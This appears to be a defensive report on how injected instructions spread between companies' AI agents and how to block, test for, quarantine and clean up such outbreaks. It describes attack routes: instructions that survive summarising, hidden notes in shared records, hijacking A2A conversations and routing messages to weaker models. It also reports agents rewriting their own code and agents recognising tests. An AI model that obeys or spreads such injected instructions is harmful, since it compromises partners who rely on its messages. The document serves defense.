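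Four buyers' resistant agents can keep an outbreak from growing among 40 suppliers' weaker ones, because the suppliers have no direct contact with one another. If agents can catch the instruction again after someone cleans them, R rises to about 1, so the protection is no longer reliable. Adding a platform whose agent is as resistant as the buyers' raises R to 0.96 even without reinfection. A resistant agent can also pass the instruction on without obeying it, by forwarding an email thread.

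Using different models is much less useful on its own. Liu measured an eigenvalue of 1.30 for three agents running on different models, compared with 1.39 for three on the same model. In a single test of different models without instructions to prefer a style of reasoning, it was 1.50. These figures describe preferences, but Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that instructions tuned on one model could spread on others. A mixed network is more likely to contain at least one agent that a given instruction can infect, but the instruction is less likely to infect nearly all of them.

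Using different models is probably most valuable when two companies supply the same part, since one injected instruction is then less likely to stop both. A buyer with only two possible sources for a part could ask which models their agents use before dividing its orders between them.

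## Reducing transmission where messages enter and leave a company

A company that has to keep its partners and its freight platform can still make each contact less likely to pass on an injected instruction by placing barriers at several points between receiving one message and sending the next. The table lists these barriers in the order a message reaches them.

| Barrier | Step of the cascade it blocks | Main cost |
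|---|---|---|
| Login checks and signatures | None, if the sender is a real partner | Little, since most systems have them |
| Fixed fields instead of free text | Arrival | A form for every kind of exchange, and staff for the exceptions |
| A reading agent with no power to act | Adoption | Delay, extra use of the model, redesigned software |
| A resistant model and a written warning | Adoption | A dearer model, and some refusals of genuine requests |
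| Limits on writing to memory and settings | Storage | Agents that remember less |
| Limits on quoting received text | Onward sending | Partners lose the thread of a conversation |
| Human approval for mass sending | Onward sending in bulk | Staff time |

### Why a valid signature doesn't make a message safe

A login check shows which account is sending a message, and a signature shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. An infected agent passes both because it writes from its own company's account and signs its own mail. The checks are still worth having because they keep out strangers posing as a partner.

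Many OpenClaw users seem to have stopped at requiring a login. Zhang and colleagues examined configuration files that users had published on GitHub. Of 36 backups of configurations that somebody had run, 29 required a login, but none restricted the agent's commands or isolated it from the computer's files. The worm in their trials travelled in sessions that were already logged in, so the login gave no protection against it.

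A2A has the same limit and other gaps. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used language models to map the protocol's first stable version as 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched the map for attacks that would work even if every party followed every rule and switched on every optional safeguard. The search produced 16 candidates. Human reviewers confirmed 11, rejected four and found that one was a duplicate.

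One confirmed weakness is that conversations have no owner. An agent stores each conversation's history under an identifier, and any logged-in client that knows the identifier can add a task to the conversation. Another customer could therefore add text to the furniture maker's conversation with the distributor, and the distributor's agent would handle the furniture maker's next request with that text in its context. Lotfi and colleagues propose tying each conversation to the client that opened it, which a company could probably enforce in its own software before the standard changes.

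The skills listed on an agent card are also only the publisher's claims, and a signature confirms who made them without showing that they are true. The proposed remedy is for a third party to vouch for the skills, but that would give no assurance about how the agent behaves once it is running.

Identity also disappears over several handovers, because each agent can identify only its immediate caller. Suppose the furniture maker's agent gives a task to the distributor's agent, which hands part of it to the carrier's agent, which hands it to a subcontractor's. The subcontractor's agent can't apply a rule such as "accept a new delivery address only from the customer", because nothing in the protocol identifies the customer. If it needs a password, its request travels back up the chain without identifying the subcontractor, and a compromised agent in the middle can keep the password and reuse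 it.

Existing login standards can already carry a signed record of every handover and restrict a credential to one recipient, as Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues point out in *Securing Agentic AI*. But the agent protocols make these features optional, so a company can't assume that its partners' partners use them. Even a complete record would show only the route a task took, and every company on that route could be genuine but have infected agents.

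A2A leaves most decisions about identity and trust to whoever implements it. The MCP specification contains no binding security requirements, according to *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards. Therefore, a supplier's statement that its agent supports either protocol is very weak evidence that the agent is safe to deal with.

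### Fixed fields instead of free text

A channel that carries only validated values stops an injected instruction at the first step, but many partners write ordinary emails. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) built a three-stage converter for such messages.

1. A language model reads the message and fills in a form with fields such as price per night or room type.
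2. An ordinary program checks every value. A room type has to be on a list, a price has to be a number, and the program deletes anything the form doesn't allow.
3. Some values, such as hotel names, can't come from a list. The program replaces each one with a label, such as "hotel_1", and restores the name when the agent replies.

The agent that acts sees only the form, which has no field for general remarks.

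Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the converter with 864 attacks in conversations about travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, attempts to manipulate its behaviour succeeded 60% of the time without protection and 3% with it. The success rate of attempts to extract private data fell from 84% to 10%, partly because a second filter makes outgoing data less precise, for example by giving the area instead of the home address. The assistants did their tasks at least as well with the protection as without it. The tests measured manipulation of one assistant, not spread between agents, but preventing an instruction from reaching an agent also prevents that agent from passing it on.

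The checking program confirms that a value is permitted, not that it is true, so the form needs limits on quantities as well.

Each kind of exchange needs its own form. The researchers had a model derive the fields from sample conversations, which saves much of the work. For a delivery query, the form could hold an order number, a status, an expected date and a reason for delay chosen from a list. Messages about a damaged load or a disputed invoice won't fit, so they have to go to a person or through a more flexible barrier.

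Converting only the routine messages to forms still reduces transmission considerably. Suppose an infected partner sends 20 free-text messages, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a complete infection. The transmission probability is then 33%. If 16 of the 20 go through a form instead, it falls to 8%, just under the threshold for the example network with its freight platform. This assumes that the infected agent doesn't mark every message as an exception, so a sudden rise in exceptions from one partner is worth investigating.

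### A reading agent with no power to act

For messages that don't fit a form, a company can split the work between two agents. One reads the message but has no tools or lasting memory and can't send mail. The other acts without seeing the message. If the first agent adopts an injected instruction, it has no way to carry it out.

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes combining fixed message formats with review by an isolated model. Software first checks that a message has the right structure, and then the isolated model judges its content against the company's policies and the sender's authority. The second check could account for weaknesses in the acting agent's model, for instance by blocking angry messages if the agent tends to give in to them.

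The weak point is the reader's output, because a written summary may contain the injected instruction in different words. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used an automated search to produce injected instructions that survive summarising and paraphrasing, and got an infection to travel three hops between agents running on different software. The reader should therefore answer set questions, such as which order the message concerns and whether anything is damaged, with values that a program can check.

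It is riskier to use the reader as a filter that deletes suspicious passages and forwards the rest. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the filter removed an obvious injection but left in another that it mistook for a request from the user, and the agent carried it out. OpenAI advises against relying on filters alone and recommends designing the system so that a deceived agent can do little harm, as a shop does when it caps the refunds its staff can give.

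Some stricter designs have a trusted model plan every action from the user's request before any model reads outside text. This works for a task like paying a list of approved invoices, but Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that it works poorly for conversations between agents, because the next step depends on the other side's answer. For example, a distributor can't plan its reply to a carrier before it learns that the truck has broken down.

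Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, say these designs add delay, give the models more text to process and require developers to restructure the application. They are promoting their own framework, so they have a reason to stress the drawbacks of others. Still, a second model does have to run for every message, and a company can't easily add this separation to an agent it buys as a finished product.

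### Resistant models and written warnings

Some text will reach the acting agent anyway, and whether the agent follows any instructions injected in it depends on the model. The best current figure is for GPT-6 Sol, which followed 2.87% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests. Even at that low rate, the risk adds up for an agent that receives many injections. If 100 different injections each had an independent 2.87% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time.

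Models can be more resistant to self-copying instructions in particular. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their automated search against Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaving its standing instructions blank to make it more vulnerable, and had great difficulty getting even the first agent to accept an instruction. They suggest that the model behaves as if its instructions always included a warning about self-spreading ideas.

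They also tested such a warning on weaker models. They added a single paragraph, which they hadn't tuned, to the end of the agent's standing instructions. It described ideas that spread from agent to agent and told the agent not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. Infections stopped completely in the main test. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the instruction from its files.

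The researchers then tried to defeat the warning by running the search for 15 generations, with more than 150 variants, against warned agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. No variant spread beyond one hop, and most failed to convince the first agent that received them.

Papadopoulos and colleagues caution that they tried to defeat the warning on only one model, and that their search tends to produce instructions with explicit references to copying themselves, which is what the warning describes. They can't rule out an attack that first persuades the agent to ignore its standing instructions, though they expect that small changes to the warning would defeat most such attacks.

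Written rules did much worse in the OpenClaw trials. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules from the user community on four models.

| Rules in the standing instructions | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| General caution | 55% |
| Also treat outside content as data | 53% |
| Also never change settings at an outsider's request | 37% |

The rules usually failed because the agent found the rule and the injected instruction in the same file, gave them equal weight and followed the more specific one. The studies used different models and attacks, so their results may differ for several reasons. One is probably that none of these rules mentions self-copying, while the successful warning is almost entirely about it.

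A warning is easy to add, but genuine requests to pass something on are common in trade. If a customer asks the distributor to tell the carrier about a new gate code, an agent with a strict warning might refuse. The warning also does nothing about an agent that quotes an email thread without following any instruction in it. A company should use it only to supplement barriers that work whatever the model decides.

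### Limits on writing to memory and settings

Injected text that an agent stores becomes dangerous again when a model reads it. Zha and Wang describe the sequence as a write, a later read and then a risky action. In three open-source agent systems, they found 31 places where stored text could return to the model's context. In 26 of them, the text entered the part that the model treats as the user's message. Models followed instructions placed there more often than those placed in their standing instructions.

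In Papadopoulos and colleagues' trials, injected instructions rarely spread when they were in files other than the standing instructions, probably because the agents had to open those files themselves. Software automatically loads many of the files Zha and Wang studied, so locking the standing instructions isn't enough. An order record that loads every time an agent prepares an invoice also needs protection.

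Zha and Wang propose several limits.

- Agents can't change settings that load at startup.
- Trusted memory accepts only entries of a fixed type, such as a delivery date, and no free-form summaries.
- Software stops an agent from storing outside text and later reading it back where it could steer a decision.
- An agent that has had to read outside text loses its riskier powers, such as changing settings or writing to other agents.

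The paper proves that these limits together prevent spread through stored files, and reports that they blocked every attack it had demonstrated without stopping ordinary work. It gives no figures for rates or overhead. The last limit would hinder a distributor's service agent, whose job is to read a customer's email and then write to the carrier. A milder version would let the agent write to the carrier only through a form.

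Zhang and colleagues ran 180 trials on each of two controls that come with OpenClaw. One restricts the commands an agent can run. The other is a sandbox, a sealed workspace that the software discards at the end of each session.

| Control | Stored the instruction | Did harm | Copied it onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

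Agents with restricted commands did no harm but still spread the instruction almost as often as before. The sandbox stopped infection whichever model the agent used, because nothing the agent wrote remained after the session.

That result may not fully apply to email, because the trials counted an infection only if the instruction lasted beyond the session. They don't show whether a sandboxed agent would quote an injected line in its next reply. A sandboxed agent also loses everything useful it has written, unless the company adds a separate, checked way to save the facts the agent needs.

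Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable configurations, 14 of them from active deployments. None had the sandbox switched on, and only three had restrictions on commands. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and 14 is a small number, but it seems safe to assume that an unfamiliar agent runs without a sandbox unless its owner can show otherwise.

### Limits on quoting received text

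An agent can write each outgoing email from checked fields and include the order number instead of the earlier thread. If the original wording matters, as in a complaint, the company can keep it on file and have a person send it on request. Attaching it automatically could still pass on an injected instruction, since the partner's agent may open the attachment.

A program can enforce the limit by comparing each outgoing message with text received from outsiders and holding it if the two share a long enough run of words, such as ten in a row. Papadopoulos and colleagues used ten-word matches, among other methods, to look for copied instructions on Moltbook. The program has to compare the underlying text, because an injected line may be invisible on screen. It also needs exceptions for addresses, part descriptions and standard contract terms, or it will hold many legitimate messages.

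Reworded instructions get past this comparison, but they may also weaken from hop to hop, as they did in the OpenClaw chains.

OpenAI uses a related check in ChatGPT. If the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, software either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

Limits on quoting mainly protect other companies, because they take effect only after the company's own agent has read the instruction and perhaps followed it. A company that pays for these limits benefits only indirectly, through partners that are less likely to become infected and send the instruction back.

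### Human approval for mass sending

If an agent sends 200 messages a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, approving them takes an hour and forty minutes a day. Few companies would keep that up. One OpenClaw user who reported losing 20 to 30 minutes a day to approval requests reduced the protection. Another found that choosing "always allow" for one harmless command had in effect allowed every command.

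*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how approval steps can fail. Reviewers who see too many requests start to approve them unread. A short label such as "update customer record" can hide a series of risky steps. Some systems also approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker could send one on a Friday evening. The paper's argument is based on system designs rather than measurements, but the OpenClaw complaints are consistent with it.

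A more practical rule is to let the agent answer whoever wrote to it, and to require approval only when it contacts an unusual number of companies or sends the same passage to several of them. The reviewer should see the full list of recipients and the complete text, including any hidden text. The messages should remain unsent if no reviewer responds.

Without a review, a limit on new recipients only delays the spread. If the freight platform's agent may write to ten new companies a day, it could still reach all 44 members of the example network in five days, and an infection at the platform lasts about a week on average. Requiring approval for mass sending also misses an agent that adds an injected line to its normal replies, one at a time. Checking for passages repeated across recipients catches some of these cases.

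### Testing the barriers with a harmless marker

Barriers often fail together. If a reading agent and an acting agent each miss 10% of injections, and their failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If both agents run on the same model and miss the same injections, up to 10% get past both. A company therefore has to test the whole route from incoming to outgoing mail.

The test needs an isolated copy of the agent. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes strict isolation for far more dangerous experiments. The researchers ran the agents in virtual machines and enforced every restriction from outside, because an agent can tamper with anything inside its own machine. Several times, an agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers blocked outgoing traffic by default and provided a store of saved downloads in place of internet access.

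A business test can follow the same principle with less equipment.

1. Copy the agent with its real model, settings and barriers. Connect it to dummy mailboxes and made-up orders, and give it passwords that work nowhere else. If the model runs on a provider's servers, allow that one connection and block the rest from outside the copy. Try to send a message out, to make sure that it fails.
2. Prepare ordinary business messages containing a harmless line that asks only for a made-up code to be repeated. Use a new code in every trial, and put the line in different places, such as the body, a remarks field and an older quoted email.
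3. Switch the barriers off and run some trials. If the code never comes out, the line is too weak to test anything.
4. Switch the barriers on. Start every trial from a fresh copy, so that nothing left over from the last one affects the result.
5. After each message, restart the agent and give it a routine task, because a stored line may take effect only later.
6. Search the reader's output, the agent's memory, the order records and the outgoing mail for the code. Note where it stopped. Count a passage whenever it reaches an outgoing message, even if the agent merely quoted it.
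7. Send genuine messages without a marker and count how many the barriers delay, damage or refuse.

If no passage occurs in *n* independent trials, the true rate of passage, *p*, could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because the chance of seeing no passage, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Thirty trials without a passage therefore show only that the rate is below about 10%, and 60 show that it is below about 5%. A single passage in 60 trials raises that limit to about 8%.

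These rates are for one message. If an infected partner sends 20 messages, each with an independent chance of getting through, that chance must be below 0.47% to keep the overall transmission probability below 9%, the threshold for the example network with its platform. Showing this takes about 640 trials in which no injected message gets through. Software can run that many overnight, but a demonstration with a dozen emails is too small to support the claim.

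### How a clean result can mislead

Repeated trials aren't always independent. If the outcome depends entirely on a message's wording, ten runs of each of six wordings give only six independent results, not 60, and the true rate could be as high as 39%. Testing more varied messages is therefore more useful than rerunning the same ones.

Testing again after every adjustment causes a different error, because a weak barrier can pass by chance. A barrier that lets through 5% of markers has a 21% chance of stopping all 30 in a test. A team that tests five times has a 70% chance of getting at least one such result, even if its changes achieved nothing. The final test should use new messages that nobody used while adjusting the barriers, and the team should accept its result.

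A test result also applies only to the model that was tested. Providers update their models, and infection rates in the OpenClaw trials differed greatly between models. *Securing Agentic AI* describes a less visible version of this problem, in which software chooses a model for each request based on cost, speed and difficulty. An attacker may be able to word a message so that it goes to a cheaper, less resistant model. The company should record which model handled each trial, test every model its agent can use, and repeat the tests after any update.

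Finally, an agent may behave differently because it recognises a test. In the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, one agent that had been warned flagged a message as a likely mind virus, then added that it would understand if this had been a genuine systems test. Another agent, already infected, read the injected instruction in its own files, remarked that this was "exactly what we were testing for" and passed it on. Suspecting a test can therefore make an agent more or less likely to spread an injected instruction. The copy's mailbox will look more like that of a normal working day if it contains old customer emails with the names changed and markers in only a few of them.

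## Setting quarantine rules

Because barriers sometimes fail, a company needs rules for quarantine, which means cutting or restricting an agent's or a company's messages to stop an instruction from spreading. It has to write them in advance because an outbreak can grow a great deal while people discuss what to do.

### What delay costs

If each infected agent infects three others, which form the next generation, and the network is large enough not to run out of agents, 121 agents are infected after four generations, including the first, and 9,841 after eight. To keep new infections from growing from one generation to the next, a quarantine has to block two thirds of transmissions, so that each infected agent infects only one other. For any reproduction number R (the number of others each agent infects without a quarantine) above 1, the share to block is 1 − 1/R.

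In this outbreak, a rule that blocks most transmissions and starts early prevents far more infections than one that blocks them all but starts late. A rule that blocks 90% of transmissions holds the total to about 156 infections if it starts after the fourth generation, but about 12,650 if it starts after the eighth. Blocking every transmission after the eighth generation still leaves 9,841 agents infected.

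The length of a generation depends on how quickly agents answer their mail. If a generation takes an hour, an outbreak that begins at six in the evening finishes its eighth generation at two in the morning. Infections spread much more slowly in the 45-member example network, because an infected agent there has only a 2% chance a day of infecting each contact. According to the threshold formula, outbreaks in that network die out if infections last less than five days on average. If the network didn't include the freight platform, the limit would be eight days.

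Quarantine deadlines may be easier to count in meetings than in days. Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that an instruction tends to spread if each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of infection per meeting. At their 55% rate, staff would have to isolate an infected agent before its second meeting, and at 17%, before its sixth.

### Blocking senders and blocking content

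In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected almost 360,000 web servers in 14 hours. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) used the worm to calculate how fast and how widely a quarantine would have to act. The simulated worm tried ten random internet addresses a second and infected every vulnerable computer it reached.

The study compared two ways to contain a worm. Address blocking refuses all traffic from computers known to be infected, while content filtering refuses any traffic that contains the worm, whoever sends it. A method counted as successful if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, no more than 1% of vulnerable computers were infected after 24 hours.

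Address blocking had to act within 20 minutes of each infection. An infected computer tried 10 addresses a second, and about 360,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable computers, so it found one about every 20 minutes. If it was blocked sooner, it infected fewer than one other computer on average. Content filtering could wait until two hours after the outbreak began, because one description of the worm then stopped every copy at once.

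For a worm ten times as fast, address blocking had to act within 3 minutes and content filtering within 18 minutes just to limit infections to 10%.

All these times apply only if every network takes part. Code Red still infected over a quarter of vulnerable computers in a day when 75% of customer networks had filters and the reaction time was two hours. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers. Filters at the 100 largest providers couldn't keep the faster worm below 18% however quickly they acted, because about 0.3% of routes remained open.

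A filter at the freight platform has the same weakness, because it leaves the direct contacts between buyers and suppliers open.

Moore and colleagues also warn against planning for the average outbreak. After four hours without quarantine, their simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable computers on average, but in about one simulation in twenty it had infected more than 80%.

### Limits on new contacts

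An infected computer contacts many new machines quickly, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has used recently. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson proposed using this difference to slow an infection automatically, without recognising it first.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes software built to slow the spread of worms from an infected computer. The computer could connect freely to the five machines it had contacted most recently. Connections to any others waited in a queue, which released one a second. If the queue reached 100, the software blocked all further connections. The software stopped a real worm, Nimda, in a quarter of a second, after a single connection had got out. A false alarm usually meant only a short wait for the user, because the software delayed connections instead of refusing them.

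The limit mainly protects other people's computers, so it needs wide adoption. Without it, the Nimda worm took about 20 minutes to infect all 16 machines on a test network. Installing the limiting software on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With the software on three quarters of them, the worm infected about half the machines in the same time, and with it on all of them, the worm didn't spread.

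For agents, a similar limit would have the same weaknesses as a daily cap on new recipients. A supplier in the example network has only three contacts, so it would never reach a limit that allows five without delay. The limit is probably most useful as a trigger. When the queue fills up, the agent's outgoing mail stops until someone has checked the queue.

### Finding the hubs without a map

Quick detection and isolation matter most at the hubs, but nobody has a full map of a supply network to identify them. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (2003), found a way to choose which members to protect without a map. A defender picks a member at random, asks it to name one of its contacts at random, and protects that contact. Well-connected members appear on many contact lists, so this method tends to find them.

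In networks with very large hubs, if members are chosen for protection at random, nearly all of them must be protected to stop an infection that always passes from one member to the next. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) reports that the contact method lowers this share to 20–25%, and that protecting the hubs directly is even more efficient when the hubs are known.

In the example network, the method picks the platform 30% of the time and one of the four buyers 59% of the time. Picking members directly at random would select them 2% and 9% of the time. A trade association could use the method to decide which companies to help first, without any company having to hand over its whole list of partners.

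### Five rules for the example network

The table compares five rules an organisation could apply to agents. It assumes that the 80 trading relationships each produce five orders a day, or 400 in total, and that the platform books transport for all of them. With no quarantine, an infection lasts about a week and R is 1.33.

| Rule | Trigger | Speed | R | Orders affected per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
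| Isolate one agent | Confirmed instruction in its outgoing mail | Minutes | 0.4 if infections then last two days on average | 10 for a supplier, 100 for a buyer; staff take over |
| Isolate a company | Several infected agents, or an infected record that they share | Up to an hour | 0.4, as above, even if some of its agents are unchecked | 10 or 100, all stopped |
| Disconnect the platform | Infection of the platform's agent | Minutes | 0.84 | 400 need booking by phone |
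| Slow all messages | Sudden rise in new contacts or repeated passages | Seconds | 1.15 with a one-day hold | 400 arrive at least a day late |
| Use only fixed fields or people | Spread between companies from an unknown source | Hours, if the forms already exist | 0.13 if one message in ten still reaches an agent as free text | 80 wait for staff, if forms cover the rest |

Isolating single agents is the least disruptive rule, and it can work even if staff miss many infections. R falls below 1 if staff find slightly more than a third of infected agents and isolate those within two days on average, assuming the agents they miss stay infected for the usual week.

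The isolation has to block communication, though. Wu and colleagues started two agent workspaces in separate containers, which are sealed-off software environments on one machine. Three test markers still passed from one to the other over a default network connection. Removing the receiver's network connection stopped this, while programs inside the container kept running.

Isolating a whole company makes sense when its agents share stored text. If the distributor isolates only its service agent, its invoicing agent can still pick up the hidden line from the order record. Other companies can't isolate the distributor's agents, but they can refuse its messages.

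Disconnecting the platform lowers the largest eigenvalue from 10 to 6.3, which reduces R from 1.33 to 0.84. Limiting its agent to fixed replies has the same effect and lets most bookings go ahead as usual. Full disconnection, which cost €2.2 million for five days in the earlier example, is therefore worthwhile only if the platform can't switch to fixed replies or its other systems are compromised too.

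An infected platform infects about 0.9 companies a day here, so there is time to confirm the infection before cutting it off. If its agent passed the instruction on ten times as easily, each day's wait would add almost nine. (The companies also need to have agreed who may order the disconnection.)

Holding messages lowers R by giving people time to discover that an agent is infected and delete its waiting messages. Delay alone doesn't lower R, since a message that arrives a day late is just as likely to infect its reader. An infected agent has a 14% chance of being discovered during a one-day hold, which reduces R to 1.15. A two-day hold would reduce it to 0.99, but customers would then wait four days for an answer to a question.

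Falling back to fixed-field forms or human staff has the largest effect and disrupts relatively few orders, provided that the company has designed the forms before an outbreak and enough staff know how to handle the exceptions.

### Most alarms will be false

Any rule that acts on a detector's alarm has to allow for how rare infected messages are. If one message in 10,000 is infected, a detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 99 infected messages and 9,999 clean ones in every million, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

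| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Infected messages | 99 | 1 |
| Clean messages | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 337 hours.

Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that when intrusions are rare, false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. With the same numbers, raising the sensitivity to 100% leaves the share of alarms that are correct at about 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% raises it to about 50%.

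Current detectors are a long way from that. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) tested defences from a prompt-injection contest on 1,000 emails from Enron. One raised no false alarms, but the others each flagged 4% to 5.7% of the emails, and 10% were flagged by at least one defence. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) used leading models as detectors on web pages. Among them, Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 3.8–4.8%. At the infection rate above, fewer than one in 300 of its alarms would be correct, even if it missed nothing.

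A detector can also have a low false-alarm rate because it rarely flags anything. *LongPIBench* (2026) ran nine detectors on long inputs for an email-summary task. Two flagged every clean input, and two others missed every attack. None kept both error rates below 20%. The test used only one type of attack, so detectors could do better or worse against other types.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) recommends judging detectors by how many attacks they catch when they flag only 1% of clean material. Even that rate of false alarms is too high for a company's daily mail if each alarm leads to a disconnection.

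One remedy is to count alarms per sender. At the 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that sends 200 clean messages a day triggers at least one alarm on 87% of days, so isolating agents at the first alarm would shut down most of the network every day. If the rule requires ten alarms in a day, a clean agent would be isolated about once in 25,000 days, or less than once a year across all 45 members. An agent that adds an instruction to half its messages would reach ten alarms after about 20 messages, but one that adds it to only five messages a day would usually avoid isolation.

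This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but they often aren't. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that trained detectors flagged some harmless security and policy text with near certainty, and that changing the alarm threshold didn't solve the problem. A supplier whose emails all end with a strict confidentiality notice could therefore trigger ten alarms every morning. The company should test the rule on several weeks of old mail to find such partners before the rule cuts them off.

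*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times as a middle course between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. For agents, a sensible version would match the response to the strength of the evidence. One alarm could justify holding a single message, several could justify holding all of a sender's free text, and only a confirmed infection would justify cutting off a company or platform.

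A separate check for injections is worth having even if it uses the same model as the agent. *BrowseSafe++* tested 15 models on tasks and found that 74% of the injections a model followed were ones the same model had flagged as attacks when its only job was to look for them.

### Why exact filters miss reworded instructions

Once staff have found an injected instruction, they can block every message that contains the same wording. This filter rarely stops a clean message, so it is safe to run automatically. In the Code Red simulations, the equivalent content filter had six times as long to act as address blocking did.

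That advantage depends on every copy being the same. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that keeps changing its form could require a new description for each infected computer, and content filtering would then do no better than address blocking. Agents often make such changes without any effort by the attacker, as they did in the belief chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues.

In the earlier outbreak, each agent infects three others. If 60% of these infections come from exact quotations and 40% from reworded versions, a perfect filter for the original wording lowers R from 3 to 1.2, so the outbreak continues to grow. The filter can't recognise any of the remaining versions. If agents start quoting one of these exactly, staff can block it too, but only after they find it.

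A detector that compares meaning can catch some reworded versions, but it also raises more false alarms. A company could block exact matches at once and hold suspected rewordings for a person to read. Sender-based rules are still necessary because they work however the instruction has changed.

### Finding and treating infected agents

Recent research has moved from screening single messages to tracing infections through a group of agents. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the agents an attacker controls from the agents they have misled. Treating only the attacker's agents isn't enough. After three rounds, attacks through poisoned memory succeeded 11% more often, and attacks through tools 30% more often, than when the researchers also treated the misled agents.

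The system checks which agents have messaged which others, since an infected agent has usually been in contact with the source or another infected agent. It replaces the attacker's agents with clean ones and corrects the replies of agents that were misled. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of tool attacks fell from 67.5% to 2.1%, and the rate for injected misinformation in common-sense questions fell from 59.3% to 23.3%. A rival method that expels suspected agents left both rates at about 50%.

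Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, argue that blocking agents also disrupts legitimate work. Their system keeps a record of each agent's incoming messages, memory, tool results and replies. A trained model traces suspicious material through this record to the earliest contaminated item. The system cleans that item and reruns the work that depended on it. In a chain of agents, this reduced the success rate of tool attacks from 44% to 6.3%.

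Jamshidi directly estimated how three measures affected R when false claims passed among six agents. Together, giving less weight to unreliable agents, checking claims and isolating some agents reduced R from 1.08 to 0.81. In networks with hubs, they reduced it from 1.21 to 0.92.

None of these three studies tested self-copying instructions between companies. All three also relied on a defender who could see every agent's messages, and no single company in a supply network can do that. A company can still trace an infection through its own agents if it records what each one read before it wrote. To trace the infection through a partner's agents, it has to ask the partner for help.

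### Reconnecting an isolated agent

Restarting an infected agent doesn't clean it, as Zhang and colleagues found with OpenClaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a more thorough clean-up, with measures such as rebuilding stored files, turning off automatic forwarding and cancelling credentials, can stop a chain of infections even if nobody fully understands the injected instruction.

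A company could reconnect an agent in these steps.

1. Keep the agent offline and save a copy of its files and logs, so that staff can trace where the instruction came from and where it went.
2. Restore the agent's settings and standing instructions from a protected copy made before the first infected message arrived.
3. Clear its memory. Re-enter any facts it needs, such as delivery dates, from a trusted source.
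4. Empty the queues of unsent mail, scheduled tasks and unfinished work. Start unfinished jobs again from the original order.
5. Search every shared file the agent could write to, including order records, spreadsheets and support tickets. Remove the instruction and anything derived from it.
6. Replace passwords and access keys, in case the agent has sent them to someone who could use them to put the instruction back.
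7. Test the agent on an isolated copy of its systems, using a harmless marker as well as routine tasks that make it open each of the cleaned stores.
8. Restore its links in stages.

Step 4 is easy to skip because the unfinished work looks useful, but a clean agent that resumes an infected agent's work may repeat the infected agent's behaviour, as happened in Wu and colleagues' handover tests.

For step 5, staff should search the files with an ordinary search program and read suspicious passages themselves, because an agent sent to clean the files could become infected.

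Step 8 can start with links that carry only fixed fields, then move to free-text links with a few partners that have finished their own clean-up, and then to the remaining partners. The platform's free-text link should come last because it has 44 contacts. If two companies supply the same part, reconnecting them in different weeks reduces the chance of losing both again.

Each stage has to last long enough for the agent to use everything it might have stored. If an agent opens certain records only when it prepares monthly invoices, two days without a problem are weak evidence that those records are safe. Staff can save time by manually starting the agent's invoicing task during the test.

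### How one uncleared store restarts an outbreak

In the hinge example, the distributor's staff reset the service agent, clear its memory and delete the infected emails, but they overlook the note on the order record. The furniture maker and the carrier clean their systems completely. All three companies reconnect on Monday, and nothing unusual happens until Friday, when the invoicing agent opens the order record. It follows the hidden instruction in the note and copies it into an invoice to the furniture maker, whose agent becomes infected again.

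If cleanup misses an infected agent and nothing else has changed, the new outbreak grows as fast as the old one. For example, if each infected agent infects three others and cleanup reaches 120 of 121 infected agents, the one it missed will bring the total back to 121 in four generations.

Many infected companies are unlikely to all remove the instruction completely. Suppose each company has six stores to clear and a 95% chance of clearing each one properly. It has a 26% chance of leaving the instruction in at least one store. If 20 companies are infected, at least one will almost certainly reconnect with the instruction still in place. Even with a 99% chance of clearing each store, the probability of this is 70%.

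Companies should therefore reduce transmission before they reconnect, for example by blocking the known wording, moving routine messages to forms or replacing a weak model. If these changes bring R down to 0.8, an overlooked copy leads to an average of five infections, including the first, before the outbreak ends.

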